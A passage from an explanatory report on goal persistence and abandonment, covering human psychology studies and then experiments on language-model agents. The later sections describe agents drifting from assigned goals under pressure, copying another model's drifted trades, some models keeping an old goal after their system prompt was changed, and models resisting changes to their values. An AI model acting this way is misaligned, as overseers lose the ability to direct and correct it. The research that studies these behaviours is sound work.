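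Molinaro et al. (2025) are testing this part of the explanation in *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias*. They suspect that people persist partly because a new goal may require sorting the same information by different rules. Their preliminary results are consistent with this, and they predict that people will persist more when the alternative goal uses different rules from the current one. Testing that prediction comes fairly close to varying k, but the effort of learning to sort information differently is hard to measure in the same units as the difficulty of a goal.

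Commitment can also protect a decision from passing temptations. The cook may know in the morning that she would rather eat at home, and still want a takeaway when she walks past the shop at seven. If having a goal makes her less likely to notice the shop, she is more likely to get the dinner she preferred that morning, just as the short-sighted robot did better with a lock on its goal.

The third explanation in the review is motivation. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may take up a sport for company or exercise, but once the game starts they mostly want to win. Wanting to win guides each move, which wanting to be healthy could not do. Similarly, a child may work hard on a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as it's finished. In both cases, a goal that began as a means becomes rewarding in itself, at least for a while, and the person may keep pursuing it after it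 stops serving its original purpose.

People also seem to pay less attention to alternatives once they have chosen a goal. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton and others, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants made gradual progress towards a chosen goal while receiving news about the value of that goal and others. The vmPFC is a region at the front of the brain. Participants increasingly ignored news about the other goals, even though they should sometimes have switched, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. According to the review, the most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen about the alternatives.

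This clearly departs from the threshold formula. If both goals bring the same kind of reward, a 10-point drop in the current goal should matter as much as a 10-point gain in the alternative, but participants reacted much more to the drop. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare their current goal with a stored standard, such as an expected rate of progress, much as an animal leaves a patch of food when the yield drops below the average for the area. A person who does this will notice a flood in the caves but may never notice that the footpaths have become easier to map.

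She may also be slow to react to the flood. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) models people as valuing a goal partly by its momentum, which is their progress so far multiplied by their current rate of progress. A caver who has mapped eight galleries at two a week has a momentum of 16. If the water slows her to one a week, her momentum drops to 8, which is still more than the 4 of a beginner who has mapped two galleries at two a week. The simulations suggest that this rule does almost as well as the best possible strategy when a goal becomes less viable gradually, rather than suddenly as in a flood.

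People in these experiments switch later than a simple comparison of rewards would recommend. Whether they switch *too* late depends on what else we count. Mental effort, a liking for takeaways and the pleasure of having a plan are all real, and the formula can include them in k or $V_A$. But if we add whatever cost fits each person's behaviour, no behaviour could contradict the formula. The one-for-one test avoids this problem because it compares two switching costs, so a hidden cost that stays the same cancels out.

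### Letting go in ordinary life

Most research on how people give up goals uses questionnaires. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty. It reports correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

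Factors that made a goal less attainable or less desirable correlated only weakly with letting it go (0.14), accounting for about 2% of the differences between people. Broader barriers, such as physical decline in old age, had no clear relation with letting go (0.04). The correlation was larger (0.36) for an action crisis, in which setbacks have piled up and a person starts to weigh whether to carry on. This fits the idea that people compare goals only when things go badly. But someone in an action crisis is already thinking about giving up, so some correlation is to be expected.

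Riddell and colleagues also looked at how people fared.

| | Wellbeing | Distress | Progress with goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a goal go | −0.03 (no clear relation) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Taking up a new goal | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 (no clear relation) |
| Being generally flexible about goals | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

People who let goals go tend to be less distressed, while those who take up new ones also tend to be happier. A supporter of the later-goal standard might expect this, since dropping A only ends a frustration, while adopting B gives the person something she can achieve. But being happier could instead make people more likely to take up new goals. Optimistic people were more likely to do so (0.41), and they may already have been happier. Only about 36% of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments, and Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence overall as low to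 moderate in quality.

These figures also combine several kinds of change that the first section separated. In this literature, taking up a new goal can mean forming a new higher-level aim, scaling down the old one, or finding another way to achieve the same end. Only forming a new higher-level aim could amount to replacing a final goal.

Some of the theories behind this research predict that people suffer when they stop working on a goal but stay attached to it. The threshold model omits this suffering. Under the present-goal standard, the robot was right to do just that after the flood, when it left the caves but still wanted the map. By its present goals, the robot in the main numerical example scored 10 if it mapped the footpaths with goal A intact and −5 if it rewrote itself first. Suppose a person in the same position would lose 20 points to longing for the caves. Leaving with her goal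 intact would then score −10, so changing the goal would be better even by her present goals, and she would have a real threshold at 105.

People may also lower a goal without giving it up. Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, reviewed 28 studies in which people could revise a target for a specific task, such as a test score. People generally raised their targets after success and lowered them after failure. The further they fell short, the more they lowered the next target (a correlation of 0.43), but this link was significantly weaker than the one between success and raising the target (0.54). People also lowered important goals less, and a few responded to failure by raising them.

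Athletes were more likely to lower their targets after failures in the second half of a season than in the first. Theobald and colleagues think that a close deadline makes people less confident of success. It also reduces the value of waiting, since there is less time for things to improve. In one study of students whose results counted towards a course grade, a significant proportion set a higher target for the next exam after missing the last one. They usually lowered the overall grade they hoped for only after repeated failure. So people seem to change how they pursue a goal before they change the goal itself, as most of the robots in this report did.

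None of this shows how difficult a goal must become before a person should switch. Riddell said in a Curtin University announcement that the next step is to find out exactly when people should stick with a goal or change course.

### Language models under pressure

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It usually gets its goal from a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it starts work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time.

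Their agents managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The agents then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that rival funds were making more money, or hear from a pension fund that needed better returns. It received no direct instruction to change its goal.

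The drift score measured how much the share of its budget that an agent put into the right stocks fell under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was to pursue profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to cut emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally considered the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its only one, greatly reduced drift in every model.

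In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were more likely to hold on to their old stocks than to buy more of the wrong kind. This looks more like the stubbornness of Chu and Schulz's participants than like giving up a difficult goal.

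The cause may be different, though. When Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier trading with meaningless filler of the same length, agents mostly drifted less. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, the agent drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

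Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put newer models through the same simulation. They scored the agent's budget at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{amount in the right stocks} - \text{amount in the wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}.$$

An agent with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and it can return to 0 by correcting its investments. The researchers also had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted.

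| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Pressure alone for 30 steps | GPT-4o-mini drifted; the newer models showed almost no drift |
| Taking over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal; Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further |
| Taking over after GPT-4o-mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and should have switched back | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps |
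| Continuing its own work after researchers changed the goal in its system prompt | GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal; Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old one |

The newer models resisted persuasion well, but many copied bad behavior from another model's record and drifted from their assigned goal. A higher pursuit cost doesn't explain the drift, because the goal had not become much harder to pursue when they took over. They had the same instructions and tools, and the main difference was the record they were given.

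Menon and colleagues also tried a hospital setting where the assigned goal had more serious consequences. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency queue, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned order. The deaths make the goal costly to the agent only if it cares about the patients, and the experiment doesn't establish whether it does. The researchers also didn't gradually raise the death rate to see whether a high enough rate would make the agents abandon the order.

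### What the drift experiments measured

A model may pursue a goal in its system prompt only as a means to being helpful, which is what developers train it to be. Arike and colleagues found that their messages pressing models to abandon a goal worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. If a pension fund's emails persuade a model that wants to be helpful that higher profits would help more people, it can abandon its emissions target without changing any final goal. One could check this by stopping the emails and seeing whether the model goes back to cutting emissions.

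Arike and colleagues didn't study goals that models acquire in training, but they mention earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, without any prompt telling them to. This is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the models were resisting changes by other people. It doesn't show what a model would do if it could change its own values and they had become costly to pursue.

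A lack of commitment is also hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how we can distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it. Some of Menon and colleagues' models correctly identified the profit goal and invested new money to pursue it, but failed to sell their old environmental stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it could also be incompetence or a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't make clear whether the budget included stocks it already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt specified this.

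Most importantly for the threshold, drift isn't a deliberate change of goal. A model that copies the previous model's trades hasn't compared two goals by any standard, so we can't infer from its behaviour how much weight it gives to its present goals. It also couldn't give anything up in exchange for rewriting its goals. Menon and colleagues add that the right action was always fairly clear in their tests, and they leave open whether agents would drift more on harder tasks.

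An experimenter could make the test more like the cave robot's choice by keeping the agent's goal in a file that the agent could edit for a fee, then varying the fee and the cost of pursuing the goal, as with the two batches of robots. Even then, the agent might edit the file only because it predicted that its user would approve.
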